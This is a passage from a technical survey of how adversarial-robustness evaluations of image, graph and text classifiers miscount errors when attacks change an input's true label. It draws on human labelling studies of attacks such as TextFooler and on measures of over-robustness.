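| DLFuzz | Adds faint noise to the pixels | 99% | 48% | 95% |
| Sinvad | Changes the compressed code from which a generative model draws the image | 58% | 8% | 50% |
| Feature Perturbations | Changes the early layers of a generative model | 53% | 37% | 100% |
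| DeepJanus | Redraws a digit from adjusted outlines | 93% | 5% | not tested |

All of these images would have counted as errors, because the classifier's answer differed from the original label. For Sinvad on house numbers, only about 8% of the apparent errors were real. People recognised a number in 90% of its images, but only 9% of those still showed the original 5. Small changes to the compressed code had produced convincing pictures of other digits. In one case people saw a plain 1, so a classifier that answered "1" was right.

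The generators failed in different ways. DeepXplore's lighting changes turned some images almost completely white or black. DeepJanus reduced house numbers to black-and-white contours, although the same method worked well for handwriting. DLFuzz preserved labels best on handwritten digits, but Riccio and Tonella note that such pixel-level changes rarely occur outside attacks or camera malfunctions. Many of its images were therefore correctly labelled but unrealistic. The generative models can produce more natural images but are more likely to change the class.

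Most of these percentages are probably too high, because Riccio and Tonella discarded every image on which the two assessors disagreed about validity, and those images are the most likely to be unclear. They made up between a quarter and a third of the house-number images. For example, the assessors agreed on 68 of DeepXplore's 100 house-number images and recognised a digit in 52 of those. Riccio and Tonella report this as 77% valid, but counting the disputed images as unclear lowers the figure to 52%.

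The ImageNet figures come from very few images. The assessors agreed on only 10 of Sinvad's 20 pizza images, and five of those 10 still showed pizza. Results for one digit and for pizza may not hold for other classes. Still, the results range from 5% to 100%, so evaluators can't apply a standard correction to generated tests. They have to check a sample from the particular generator and dataset.

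Automatic checks would make this less work, and Riccio and Tonella tried two. Both use a network trained to compress and reconstruct the training images, and they reject any image that it reconstructs badly. On average, their results matched human judgments of validity 78% of the time. But they test only whether an image resembles the training data. Both accepted all of Sinvad's house-number images, including the many that no longer showed a 5.

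### Corrupted images and the human yardstick

Enough blur, noise or frost will hide any object, even though these corruptions aren't designed to exploit a classifier's weak points. ImageNet-C, a widely used test of robustness to such corruption, applies each type to photographs at five preset strengths. A brightness increase that washes out a sunny scene may improve a dark one, so a preset strength can't guarantee that an image still shows its class.

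Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, proposed testing a classifier only within the range of corruption that people can cope with. They measured each change with visual information fidelity, or VIF, a formula that estimates how much of the visual information in the original survives. Their measure of visual change is

Δ = 1 − VIF

Δ runs from 0 for no visible loss to 1 for complete loss. It is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image.

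About 2,000 people then viewed images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether each one contained a car. For each of eight types of corruption, five people judged each of 1,000 altered images, and others judged the originals. Hu and colleagues sorted the altered images by Δ and looked for the point where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. For frost, this point was 0.84 on ImageNet photographs and 0.61 on the tiny CIFAR-10 images, so a class disappears sooner when the original has less detail.

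The requirement for a classifier is that its accuracy on images up to this limit, *m*ₜ, be no lower than its accuracy on the originals, *m*₀. The difference *m*₀ − *m*ₜ is the reliability distance. To pass with 95% confidence, a classifier needs

(*m*₀ − *m*ₜ) + 1.645 × σ ≤ 0

where σ is the standard error of the difference. For ResNet-50 with added Gaussian noise, the distance was 0.0045 and σ was 0.0061. The left side comes to 0.0145, so the network failed.

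None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested passed, but failing doesn't necessarily mean a large loss of accuracy. ResNet-50's accuracy dropped by less than half a percentage point on a yes-or-no task where it was more than 99% accurate. Even a classifier with equal accuracy on clean and corrupted images would fail, since σ is always above zero in a finite sample. How far a network fell short is therefore more informative than whether it passed. ResNet-50 fell short by at most about half a point in the four ImageNet tests, whereas one CIFAR-10 network lost 8 points when the contrast changed.

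The human limit also depends on the size of the experiment. With more participants, a smaller drop in human accuracy would become statistically significant, and the permitted range would shrink. Because the limit describes an average, some images inside it will be unreadable and some outside it will be clear. So Hu and colleagues' rule for choosing how much corruption to test cannot replace a judgement about each image.

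Their comparison with existing tests is still useful. ImageNet-C's brightness changes went beyond what people could tolerate, while its Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost stopped short of the human limit. So a single test can include images that nobody could fairly be expected to recognise and omit difficult ones that people can recognise.

Two years later, several of the same researchers replaced the cut-off with a comparison over the whole range. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) recruited 7,718 people and used 14 types of corruption in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. Participants again had a fifth of a second per image, but chose among 16 categories. They gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted images and 50,000 on originals.

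For people and for each network, the researchers drew a smooth curve of accuracy against Δ. The area under the curve is the average accuracy when every degree of visual change counts equally. Write *H* for the human area and *M* for the network's. Let *h* be the average human lead, counting only the parts of the range where people are ahead, and *g* the network's average lead where it is ahead. The researchers then compute two scores:

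Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) = 1 − *h* / *H*

Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) = *g* / *M*

Suppose for simplicity that the range has five equal bands:

| Visual change Δ | People | Network | Human lead | Network lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 95% | 90% | 5 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 95% | 85% | 10 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 90% | 75% | 15 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 80% | 60% | 20 | 0 |
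| 0.8 to 1 | 40% | 50% | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 80% | 72% | 10 | 2 |

HMRI is 1 − 10/80, or 87.5%, and MRSI is 2/72, or 2.8%. Dividing the two averages would give 72/80, or 90%. This ratio is higher because the network's good results on nearly unreadable images offset its mistakes on clear ones. They don't offset them in HMRI, so HMRI better measures whether a network recognises what people can see.

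Shen and colleagues report both scores for a standard ResNet-50 under three types of corruption. Their definitions imply that *H* = *M* × (1 − MRSI) / HMRI, so one can also work out how people did:

| Corruption | People (calculated) | ResNet-50 | HMRI | MRSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median blur | 84% | 53.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |
| Frost | 81% | 42.9% | 52.1% | 1.1% |
| Glass blur | 82% | 46.8% | 56.9% | 0.3% |

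These figures give a rough upper limit on the share of the network's errors that unreadable images could explain. With frost, people were wrong about 19% of the time and the network 57%. Even if every human error meant that the image no longer showed its class, unreadable images would account for only about a third of the network's errors. The proportion is similar for the two blurs. Most of the network's errors were therefore on images that people could recognise, even at a glance.

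Fine-tuning on about 12,000 photographs with these corruptions raised the network's HMRI to 82.8% for median blur, 69.0% for frost and 77.0% for glass blur. The improvement was large, but the test used the same types of corruption as the training.

A better spread of test images can also change which network looks more robust. Shen and colleagues divided the range of Δ into 40 bins and counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C covered 44% of the bins, with almost no coverage below 0.5, while their own test set covered 87%. Two networks swapped ranks between the two tests because ImageNet-C has few images with mild noise.

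None of the 21 networks matched human accuracy over the full range of Gaussian noise, but the best three beat people above Δ = 0.85, where little of the picture is left. They may have been using traces of the object that people can't pick up in so short a time. Such answers are right if the label comes from the original photograph, but there may be no right answer if the label depends on what a person can see in the altered one.

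The brief exposure makes for a fairer comparison with networks that process an image in a single pass, but it also means that some human errors reflect haste. With more time, people would probably do better, and the networks' relative scores would fall. Weighting every degree of change equally is also a choice. Light frost will be far more common than heavy frost for a camera in a mild climate, and Shen and colleagues note that an evaluator can change the weights to suit the application.

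They also measure consistency, the share of images on which the answer stays the same after corruption, whether or not it was right. Three networks were at least as consistent as people throughout the range of Gaussian noise. The comparison is uneven because no participant saw both versions of a photograph, so human consistency compares answers from different people, while a network is compared with itself. Consistency also gives full credit for keeping the original answer when almost none of the picture remains, which is hard to defend as a sign of good vision.

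## When should a robust classifier change its answer?

When the budget lets attackers change an input's true label, robust accuracy rewards over-robust classifiers, which ignore real differences. Kim, Parviainen and Malde illustrate this in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* with two points on a plane. The point at (1, 1) belongs to class A and the point at (2, 1) to class B. With a budget of 1, an attacker can move either point exactly onto the other.

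To be robust at (1, 1), a classifier must answer "A" everywhere within a distance of 1. That includes (2, 1), where the right answer is "B". A classifier that is correct at both points is therefore robust at neither, so it has 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. A classifier that always answers "A" scores 50% on both measures, so it ranks above the correct classifier on robust accuracy.

With a budget below 0.5, the regions around the two points don't overlap, and a classifier can score 100% on both measures. But then the two closest points would limit the budget for the whole dataset, and the evaluator wouldn't test larger changes that are harmless elsewhere.

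Two changes of the same size can also have very different effects. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, shows two alterations to a photograph of a goldfinch. Both have a total size of 19, measured as in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, while the other adds noise that people can't see. A test that allows changes up to size 19 counts it as an error if the classifier changes its answer to "pineapple", while a test with a lower limit excludes the noise.

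A better distance measure would solve this if it always put members of the same class closer together than members of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had the measure could label every input correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

### Which label should count?

Adversarial risk is the probability that an attack can succeed on an input. Researchers have no universally agreed definition of it, as *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) points out. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions by what they compare with the classifier's answer on the altered input. Write *c(x)* for the true label of *x*, and suppose that the true boundary between A and B lies halfway between the two points. With a budget of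 1, the definitions give these results:

| An attack succeeds if the answer on *x′* differs from | Formula | Successes against the correct classifier | Successes against "always A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the original prediction | *f(x′)* ≠ *f(x)* | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| the original label | *f(x′)* ≠ *c(x)* | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| the altered input's own label | *f(x′)* ≠ *c(x′)* | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Robust accuracy compares the classifier's answer on an altered input with the original input's true label. Another definition compares it with the classifier's answer on the original input. Diochnos and colleagues recommend a third, which uses the altered input's own true label, because it is the only one under which every successful attack is a mistake by the classifier. All three definitions agree if the classifier is right on the original inputs and no permitted change alters a true label.

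Otherwise, they can disagree widely. Suppose people qualify for a benefit if two particular boxes on a form are ticked, but a program has learned to require ticks in those two boxes and in 18 irrelevant ones. If each box has an even chance of being ticked, a formula from Diochnos and colleagues implies that an attacker must change about ten boxes on average to change the program's answer. But producing a mistake takes only about one change on average, and never more than three. Ticking the two relevant boxes makes the person qualify while the program still says no, so most of the program's apparent robustness is over-robustness.

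Whether the original label is still correct depends on what the attacker changed. If a loan applicant lies about her income, her chance of repaying stays the same. The lender wants the label that is correct for her, even if most people with the income she claims do repay. If she actually gets a better-paid job, her chance of repaying may change, and so may the correct prediction. Altering a picture of a digit is usually like the second case, because the classifier's task is to read what the picture shows.

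The test can still be hard when the classifier's answer is compared with the altered input's own label. For inputs made of 10,000 random bits, Diochnos and colleagues show that an attacker can raise any classifier's error rate from 1% to 50% by changing about 117 bits, and to 99% by changing about 234, because most inputs are close to one that the classifier already gets wrong. The result assumes that every string of bits is equally likely, which isn't true of photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes occupy a small fraction of the space of possible images, and that this fraction shrinks rapidly as the number of pixels grows.

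Another approach is to ignore label-changing inputs. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, use a reference classifier *g*, such as a person, to decide which changes count. An attack within the budget succeeds only if

*f(x)* = *g(x)*, *g(x′)* = *g(x)* and *f(x′)* ≠ *g(x)*

An attack succeeds only if the classifier starts with the right answer and then changes it while the reference keeps the same answer. The attacker can no longer succeed by moving (1, 1) onto (2, 1), so the correct classifier has an adversarial risk of zero. The program that always answers "A" also has a risk of zero, because its answer never changes. This definition removes the unfair penalty but doesn't detect over-robustness.

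Suggala and colleagues use it to question the common claim that robustness must reduce accuracy. A Bayes-optimal classifier always picks the most likely class, so no classifier has a lower error rate on ordinary inputs. They prove that if the reference is Bayes-optimal, minimising ordinary error plus any positive multiple of their adversarial risk produces a Bayes-optimal classifier. If the risk is instead measured against the original label, the proof works only if there is a Bayes-optimal classifier whose boundary no permitted change can cross.

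They tested this on points from two squares separated by a gap of 2, with labels that disagreed with the more likely class 30% of the time. Training for robustness left ordinary error at its minimum of 30% for budgets up to 1, which is half the gap. With larger budgets, the error could rise if the training put enough weight on robustness.

An evaluator needs labels for the altered inputs to apply either correction to real data. People can label a few hundred images. For larger sets, Suggala and colleagues suggest using a "teacher" network in place of the true labeller when training classifiers. Evaluators who used one to score attacks could miss real errors. If the same faint pattern fools both the teacher and the classifier, the evaluator will conclude that the label has changed and won't count the failure.

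### Digits that people relabel and robust networks don't

Tramèr and colleagues tried to alter images so that their true label changed, starting with handwritten digits from MNIST. For an image of an 8, their program searched the training set for the most similar image of another digit, say a 3, after trying small shifts and rotations. It then copied parts of the difference between the two into the image of the 8. One version of the program changed as few pixels as possible, and another changed each pixel by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered images by hand in an editor that enforced the same limits.

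Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on the same new digit:

| How the researchers altered the image | Share of images on which people agreed on a new label |
|---|---|
| Not altered | 0% |
| Few pixels (typically about 25) | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by program | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
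| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by program | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

The difference between 37% and 88% shows that an automatic search can fail to find a label-changing image even when one exists within the budget.

The researchers then tested classifiers on the images whose labels had changed. The table shows how often each classifier gave the new label:

| Images | Ordinary network | Adversarial training at 0.3 | Binary-ABS, another robust classifier |
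|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, for comparison | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Few pixels changed | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 51% | 16% | 8% |

Earlier work reported a robust accuracy of 60% for Binary-ABS at a budget of 0.4. All the robust classifiers in the study did worse than the ordinary one. Even a network trained at a budget of 0.2 did worse than the ordinary one on images altered by 0.3 or more. So training with a budget too small to include these images can still make a classifier ignore the changes to them.

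These percentages do not estimate how often the classifiers miss real differences in practice, because the researchers designed the images to stay close to their originals and some rows are based on only a few dozen images. The comparison between classifiers is more reliable because they were all tested on the same images.

The provably robust network was guaranteed to keep the correct original label on 87% of the test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 images that the program had altered by up to 0.4, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). People gave 37 of the 100 images a different label from the original, so a classifier that never changed its answer would have scored about the same.

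The proof also guarantees that the network makes some errors. If the hand-altered images are typical, 88% of test images have a version within the budget whose correct label is different. The proof guarantees that the network's answer stays the same within the budget for 87% of test images. At least 75% of test images (88 + 87 − 100) must therefore be in both groups, and the network gets the label-changing versions of these images wrong. If evaluators used the altered input's own label, the network's accuracy under the worst permitted change could be at most 25%.

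Tramèr and colleagues attribute such a classifier's high accuracy on ordinary digits to features that predict the class in a tidy dataset but don't define it. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8.

They also give an artificial example in which the true class depends only on the sign of the first number, which is +0.5 or −0.5. A second number is +1 or −1 and has the same sign as the first in, say, 99% of the collected data. A classifier that looks only at the second number then has about 99% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.99, because no permitted change can flip that number's sign. But a change of just over 0.5 to the first number flips the true class without changing the classifier's answer.

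Training on rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than the ordinary network.

Evaluators can test every classifier on these same images, because the researchers didn't design them against any particular one, and people have to label them only once. But the program compares images pixel by pixel, which makes some sense for centred digits and much less for photographs. An earlier paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), had called for numerical measures of this kind of failure.

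### Graphs whose true classes are known

Gosch and colleagues devised such a measure for graphs, where people can't easily judge an altered input by looking at it. Their artificial graphs have 1,000 items in two equally likely classes. Two items have a 0.63% chance of being linked if they share a class and a 0.15% chance if they don't, so each item has about four links. Each item also has 21 numbers drawn from a bell curve around its class's average.

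They controlled how informative the numbers were by varying the distance between the class averages. At a distance of one standard deviation, the best possible classifier is right 68.4% of the time from the numbers alone and 91.7% of the time if it also uses the links. In this setting, the researchers connected each test item to items of the other class and used the known probabilities to check whether its own likelier class had changed:

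| Changes to the item's links | Items whose likelier class changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 25.7% |
| 3 | 46.8% |
| 4 | 66.6% |
| Its number of links plus 2 | 99.4% |

Attacks on graphs commonly use budgets of this size. For 99.4% of items, at least one alteration within the largest budget changes the label. The share of invalid graphs among those an attack produces may be lower, since an attack may fool the classifier with fewer changes. The 99.4% figure also depends heavily on the other information about an item. It fell to 9.1% when the class averages were five standard deviations apart, so that an item's numbers nearly determined its class.

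In the formula for over-robustness, *R(f)* is the number of link changes a prediction survives divided by the item's number of links, averaged over all test items. *R(f, g)* is the same average, except that it counts only changes that leave the likelier class the same, according to the reference *g*. Then

over-robustness = 1 − *R(f, g)* / *R(f)*

Here is an invented example with three items:

| Item | Links | Changes the prediction survives | Of these, changes that leave the class the same |
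|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

*R(f)* is (2/2 + 3/4 + 5/5) / 3 = 0.917, and *R(f, g)* is (1/2 + 3/4 + 4/5) / 3 = 0.683. Over-robustness is therefore 1 − 0.683/0.917, or about 25%.

A classifier that ignores links gives the same answer however the links change. When the numbers carried almost no information, 43% of such a classifier's measured robustness under a weak attack was over-robustness. Its predictions were also nearly worthless, since even the best classifier without links was right only 50.8% of the time.

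A low over-robustness figure isn't enough by itself either, because a classifier may change its answer at the slightest alteration. Gosch and colleagues therefore combine both kinds of failure:

robustness loss = *a* × *A* + *b* × *O*

*A* is the probability that some permitted change alters the classifier's answer while the item's true class stays the same. *O* is the probability that some permitted change alters the true class while the classifier's answer stays the same. Both probabilities cover only items that the classifier initially gets right. The evaluator chooses the weights *a* and *b*.

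A program that always gives the same answer has a perfect *A* of 0. But it answers about half the original items correctly, and at the largest budget in the table, nearly all of those items have an alteration that changes the label. So *O* is about 0.5. With both weights set to 1, the loss is also about 0.5, compared with zero for the best possible classifier.

Gosch and colleagues combine a classifier's score for resisting real attacks, *u*, and its score for avoiding over-robustness, *v*, into an overall score, where higher is better. They use the harmonic mean, 2*uv* / (*u* + *v*), so a good score on one can't make up for a very poor score on the other. If *u* were 0.9 and *v* were 0.3, the ordinary average would be 0.6 and the harmonic mean 0.45.

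The researchers added label propagation to the standard graph network. This method spreads the known labels of some items along the links to their neighbours. It reduced over-robustness from 30.3% to 20.9%, with no loss of accuracy.

The true probabilities are unknown for real graphs, so nobody can calculate *R(f, g)* for them directly. Gosch and colleagues looked for indirect signs in Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers joined by citations. For papers with a single link, a typical prediction stayed the same after more than ten links to papers of one other class were added. They suspect that the most stable predictions are over-robust. That is plausible, but if a paper's own words make its subject obvious, a classifier should keep its answer however many misleading citations someone adds. An evaluator could ask experts to label a sample of the altered papers, or build artificial graphs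 that resemble the real one, though the second method is reliable only to the extent that the graphs are similar.

### Letting the nearest example decide

Kim and colleagues wanted a score that needs no reference classifier. They keep the usual budget but also require an altered input to stay closer to its original than to any other example in the dataset. The region that meets this requirement is called a Voronoi cell. In the two-point example, the attacker can move (1, 1) almost to the halfway point between it and (2, 1), but no further in that direction. A correct classifier with its boundary at that halfway point scores 100% with any budget, and the program that always answers "A" scores 50%.

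For budgets smaller than half the distance between the two closest examples, the new score equals ordinary robust accuracy. For larger budgets, each altered input effectively takes the label of its nearest example. Kim and colleagues prove that the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives every input the label of the closest training example, has the best possible score for an unlimited budget. The only other classifiers that match it are those that differ from it only on inputs with more than one nearest example.

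The proof covers only the training examples and assumes that each has one definite class. That assumption matters because real classes can overlap. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) shows that where an input could belong to either class, a nearest-neighbour classifier loses all its robustness as the training set grows. Examples of both classes then lie very close to every such input, so a tiny change is enough to make its nearest neighbour one with the other label.

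Taking a vote among many neighbours solves this in theory, but the number required grows at least in proportion to √(*d* × *n* × log *n*), where *d* is the number of values per input and *n* is the number of training examples. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image and 50,000 training images, that is about 41,000 neighbours, or most of the training set, if the constant of proportionality is 1.

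Nearest-neighbour classifiers have scored well in robustness tests. *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) reports that they had higher average robust accuracy against varied attacks than networks trained with TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that one kept 78% accuracy on altered digits that reduced a robust network's accuracy to 0%. When the researchers attacked the nearest-neighbour classifier directly, the altered images began to look like digits of the new class. The robust network mostly kept its original answers on these images, which the researchers suggest was arguably as much of an error as falling for an ordinary attack.

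Kim and colleagues' score is the easiest of these corrections to apply, because an evaluator can calculate it for any labelled dataset with a measure of distance. But for photographs, the nearest image is a poor guide to the true label. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiments, ordinary photographs were typically about 130 apart, while replacing the goldfinch with a pineapple moves the image by only 19. The altered image is therefore still at least 111 from any photograph that was 130 from the original. Its nearest example remains the original goldfinch, so the score would still count only "goldfinch" as correct. The second limit stops an attacker from reaching other examples in the dataset, but it still allows many images outside the dataset whose true label has changed.

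### How overlapping classes limit robust accuracy

When classes overlap, no classifier can be right every time, and an attack makes the overlap worse. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) calculates the limit for two classes whose members follow bell curves of the same shape. An attacker can move every input towards the other class by the full budget. The lowest possible error rate under attack therefore equals the lowest possible error rate without an attack if each class's average were moved towards the other by that amount. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) uses the term "adversarial Bayes classifier" for any classifier with the lowest possible adversarial risk.

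Suppose each input is a single number. The common class makes up 80% of inputs and has an average of +1, the rare class has an average of −1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. An attacker may change each number by 0.5. The formula then gives these results:

| Classifier | Answers "common" above | Clean accuracy | Rare inputs recognised without an attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
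| Most accurate without an attack | −0.69 | 88.8% | 62% | 79.2% |
| Most accurate under attack | −1.39 | 86.3% | 35% | 81.4% |
| Always answers "common" | no limit | 80.0% | 0% | 80.0% |

No classifier can have a robust accuracy above 81.4% here. To reach that limit, a classifier must fail to recognise nearly half of the rare inputs that the most accurate classifier recognises. The program that never recognises a rare input also has higher robust accuracy than the most accurate classifier.

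The attack lowers the most accurate classifier's score by 9.6 points, all from inputs that it moves past −0.69, where the other class is more likely. If the attacker has changed the objects being measured, these are label-changing inputs, and the classifier's adversarial risk is zero under Suggala and colleagues' definition. If the attacker has only falsified the measurements, the original labels still apply and the lost points are real errors, though no classifier could avoid most of them.

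Nobody can calculate such a ceiling for real images, because that would require knowing how likely every possible image is in each class. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier argument that the usual budgets are small enough to avoid a conflict between accuracy and robustness. If images from different classes are always more than twice the budget apart, some classifier could in principle reach 100% robust accuracy on them. But that classifier would have to keep its answer on every altered image within the budget, including any that people now see as another class. Bartoldson and colleagues' raters found such images at the standard CIFAR-10 budget.

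## How many adversarial sentences keep their meaning?

Evaluators of image classifiers can keep changes to an image small enough that most labels stay correct. Text has no equivalent limit, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a sentence full of typing errors can remain clear. Between 2020 and 2023, several research groups asked people to read the output of popular text attacks. Their results imply that between 14% and 96% of the outputs from one attack, TextFooler, are invalid. The estimates vary largely because the groups disagreed about what an attack has to preserve.

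These studies mostly tested BERT, a language model from 2018 that developers train further to classify text, and its close relatives. Most of the attacks replace words one at a time or misspell them. Attacks that use a current language model can rewrite a whole passage, so the percentages may not hold for them.

### Why a small change isn't a safe one

A typical word-swap attack hides each word of a text in turn and measures how far the classifier's confidence in the right answer falls. It then takes the most influential word, looks up possible replacements and picks one that lowers the confidence. It repeats this with the next word until the classifier's answer changes or no candidates remain. Character attacks choose words in much the same way but misspell them. TextBugger, for example, drops a letter, swaps two letters, inserts a space or writes "fo01ish" for "foolish".

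Many attacks use a numerical measure of similarity to limit the change. A program turns each word or sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. TextFooler accepts a new word only if its cosine with the old one is at least 0.5, and a new sentence only if the cosine is at least 0.878.

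Other attacks ask a language model which words would fit in the gap. That keeps the sentence fluent but not necessarily its meaning, since "hate" fits after "I" as well as "love" does. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, give an example from a 22-word film review that begins "I love the way that it took chances". An attack called BERT-Attack changed four words, including "love", which became "hate". The table isolates that swap and compares it with two typing errors in the same review. Suppose that a classifier answers "negative" to both altered versions:

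| Version | Words changed | Correct label | Classifier's answer | Raw score counts it as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 of 22 | positive | positive | correct |
| "love" becomes "hate" | 1 of 22 | negative | negative | an error |
| "chances" becomes "chancs", "take" becomes "takke" | 2 of 22 | positive | negative | an error |

Suppose a classifier labels a review "positive", then switches to "negative" both when "love" is changed to "hate" and when several words are misspelled. Only the second switch is a mistake, because the misspellings don't change the review's meaning. A limit of one changed word per review would allow the swap that reverses the label and forbid the harmless typing errors. A classifier that still answered "positive" after "love" became "hate" would be over-robust, meaning that it keeps its answer when the correct label has changed.

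### Tightening the similarity limits

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tested TextFooler and the older GeneticAttack. They showed people the original and altered texts and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They required an average of 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one case, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

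The researchers then used human ratings to find stricter limits. They raised the minimum cosine to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a program that rejects new grammatical errors. They ran the stricter version of TextFooler against BERT:

| Texts | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
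| Yelp reviews of businesses | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The limit on word similarity lowered the success rate the most. For the single sentences, removing only that limit raised the rate from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing only the sentence limit raised it to 28.7%, and removing only the grammar check raised it to 11.6%.

Stricter limits also reject acceptable swaps, so the stricter attack can miss real errors, and its results don't show that 88% of TextFooler's original successes on those sentences were invalid. An average rating above 4 doesn't guarantee that every output is valid, and the Yelp average is still below the standard. Some of the remaining errors are certainly real. For example, BERT changed its answer from "negative" to "positive" when "Skip the film" became "Skip the films".

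Loose limits also made TextFooler look better than GeneticAttack. TextFooler's reported success rates were higher, but it allowed replacement words with a cosine similarity as low as 0.5, while GeneticAttack required at least 0.75. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same limits, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% versus 91.1% under the loose limits and 12.0% versus 10.6% under the strict ones.

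Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found another gap in TextFooler's limits. After each swap, the program compares the new sentence with the previous version instead of the original. A cosine of 0.878 corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees. Three swaps that each turned the embedding by that much in the same direction would all pass the check, but together they would turn it by 86 degrees. The final sentence's cosine with the original would then be only about 0.07.

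They changed the program to compare every version with the original and kept the same 0.878 limit. The attack's success rate fell from 84.99% to 24.95% on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, and from 90.47% to 49.22% on Yelp. Their AG News classifier had a clean accuracy of 94.57%, so if the success rates cover only the articles it originally classified correctly, its robust accuracy rises from about 14% to 71%.

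### Judging one word at a time

The creators of text attacks had usually reported good results from their own human tests. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, used two judges for each task and asked them whether the altered sentence was similar to the original. Morris and colleagues object that people may call two sentences similar because they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. Hauser and colleagues similarly argue that readers of a long document may not look closely at a few altered words.

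They therefore highlighted each swap. For each of four attacks, they collected 100 swaps with some of the surrounding text and asked five online workers whether the change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column of this table gives the share of swaps with an average rating above 5, which corresponds to "somewhat agree":

| Attack | Source of the new words | Limits | Success rate on Yelp | Swaps that people accepted |
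|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | The 50 nearest words by embedding | Cosine of 0.5 for words, 0.878 for sentences | 90.5% | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet, a database of synonyms | None | 92.2% | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 48 suggestions from BERT | Cosine of 0.2 for sentences, at most 40% of words changed | 93.5% | 7% |
| BAE | 50 suggestions from BERT | Cosine of 0.936 for sentences | 31.5% | 3% |

BAE has the strictest limit on sentence similarity and the worst ratings, so a high cosine similarity between two sentences doesn't guarantee that they mean the same thing. PWWS did better when people saw the two words without context, and they accepted 21% of its swaps in that setting. Its synonyms often fit some sense of the word but not the one used in the sentence.

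Most attacks change several words. To estimate how many complete attacks were valid, Hauser and colleagues required every swap in the text to be acceptable. If *q* is the share of acceptable swaps and *p(i)* is the share of attacks that change *i* words, then

share of valid attacks ≈ *p*(1) × *q* + *p*(2) × *q*² + *p*(3) × *q*³ + …

With TextFooler's *q* of 0.24, a one-word attack has a 24% chance of being valid, a two-word attack 5.8% and a three-word attack 1.4%. Only 11% of the examples that the researchers generated from their AG News training articles differed from the original by one or two words. The formula gives about 4% valid attacks for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, so the researchers concluded that 96% to 99% of attacks don't preserve meaning.

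The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. The researchers think this makes their estimate too high, partly because the last swap in an attack is often the weakest. But acceptable swaps may also cluster in certain texts, which would raise the share of valid attacks. If *q* were 0.48 in half of the texts and 0 in the other half, the average would still be 0.24, but 11.5% of two-word attacks would be valid instead of 5.8%.

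A bigger problem for correcting robustness scores is that a sentence's meaning can change without changing its label. Turning the "romantic ride" into a "motorbike" makes the review nonsensical but not negative. The 96% figure therefore can't serve as the invalid share λ for a sentiment classifier. It may be closer to the true share for tasks that depend on exact meaning, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

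### What label do readers give?

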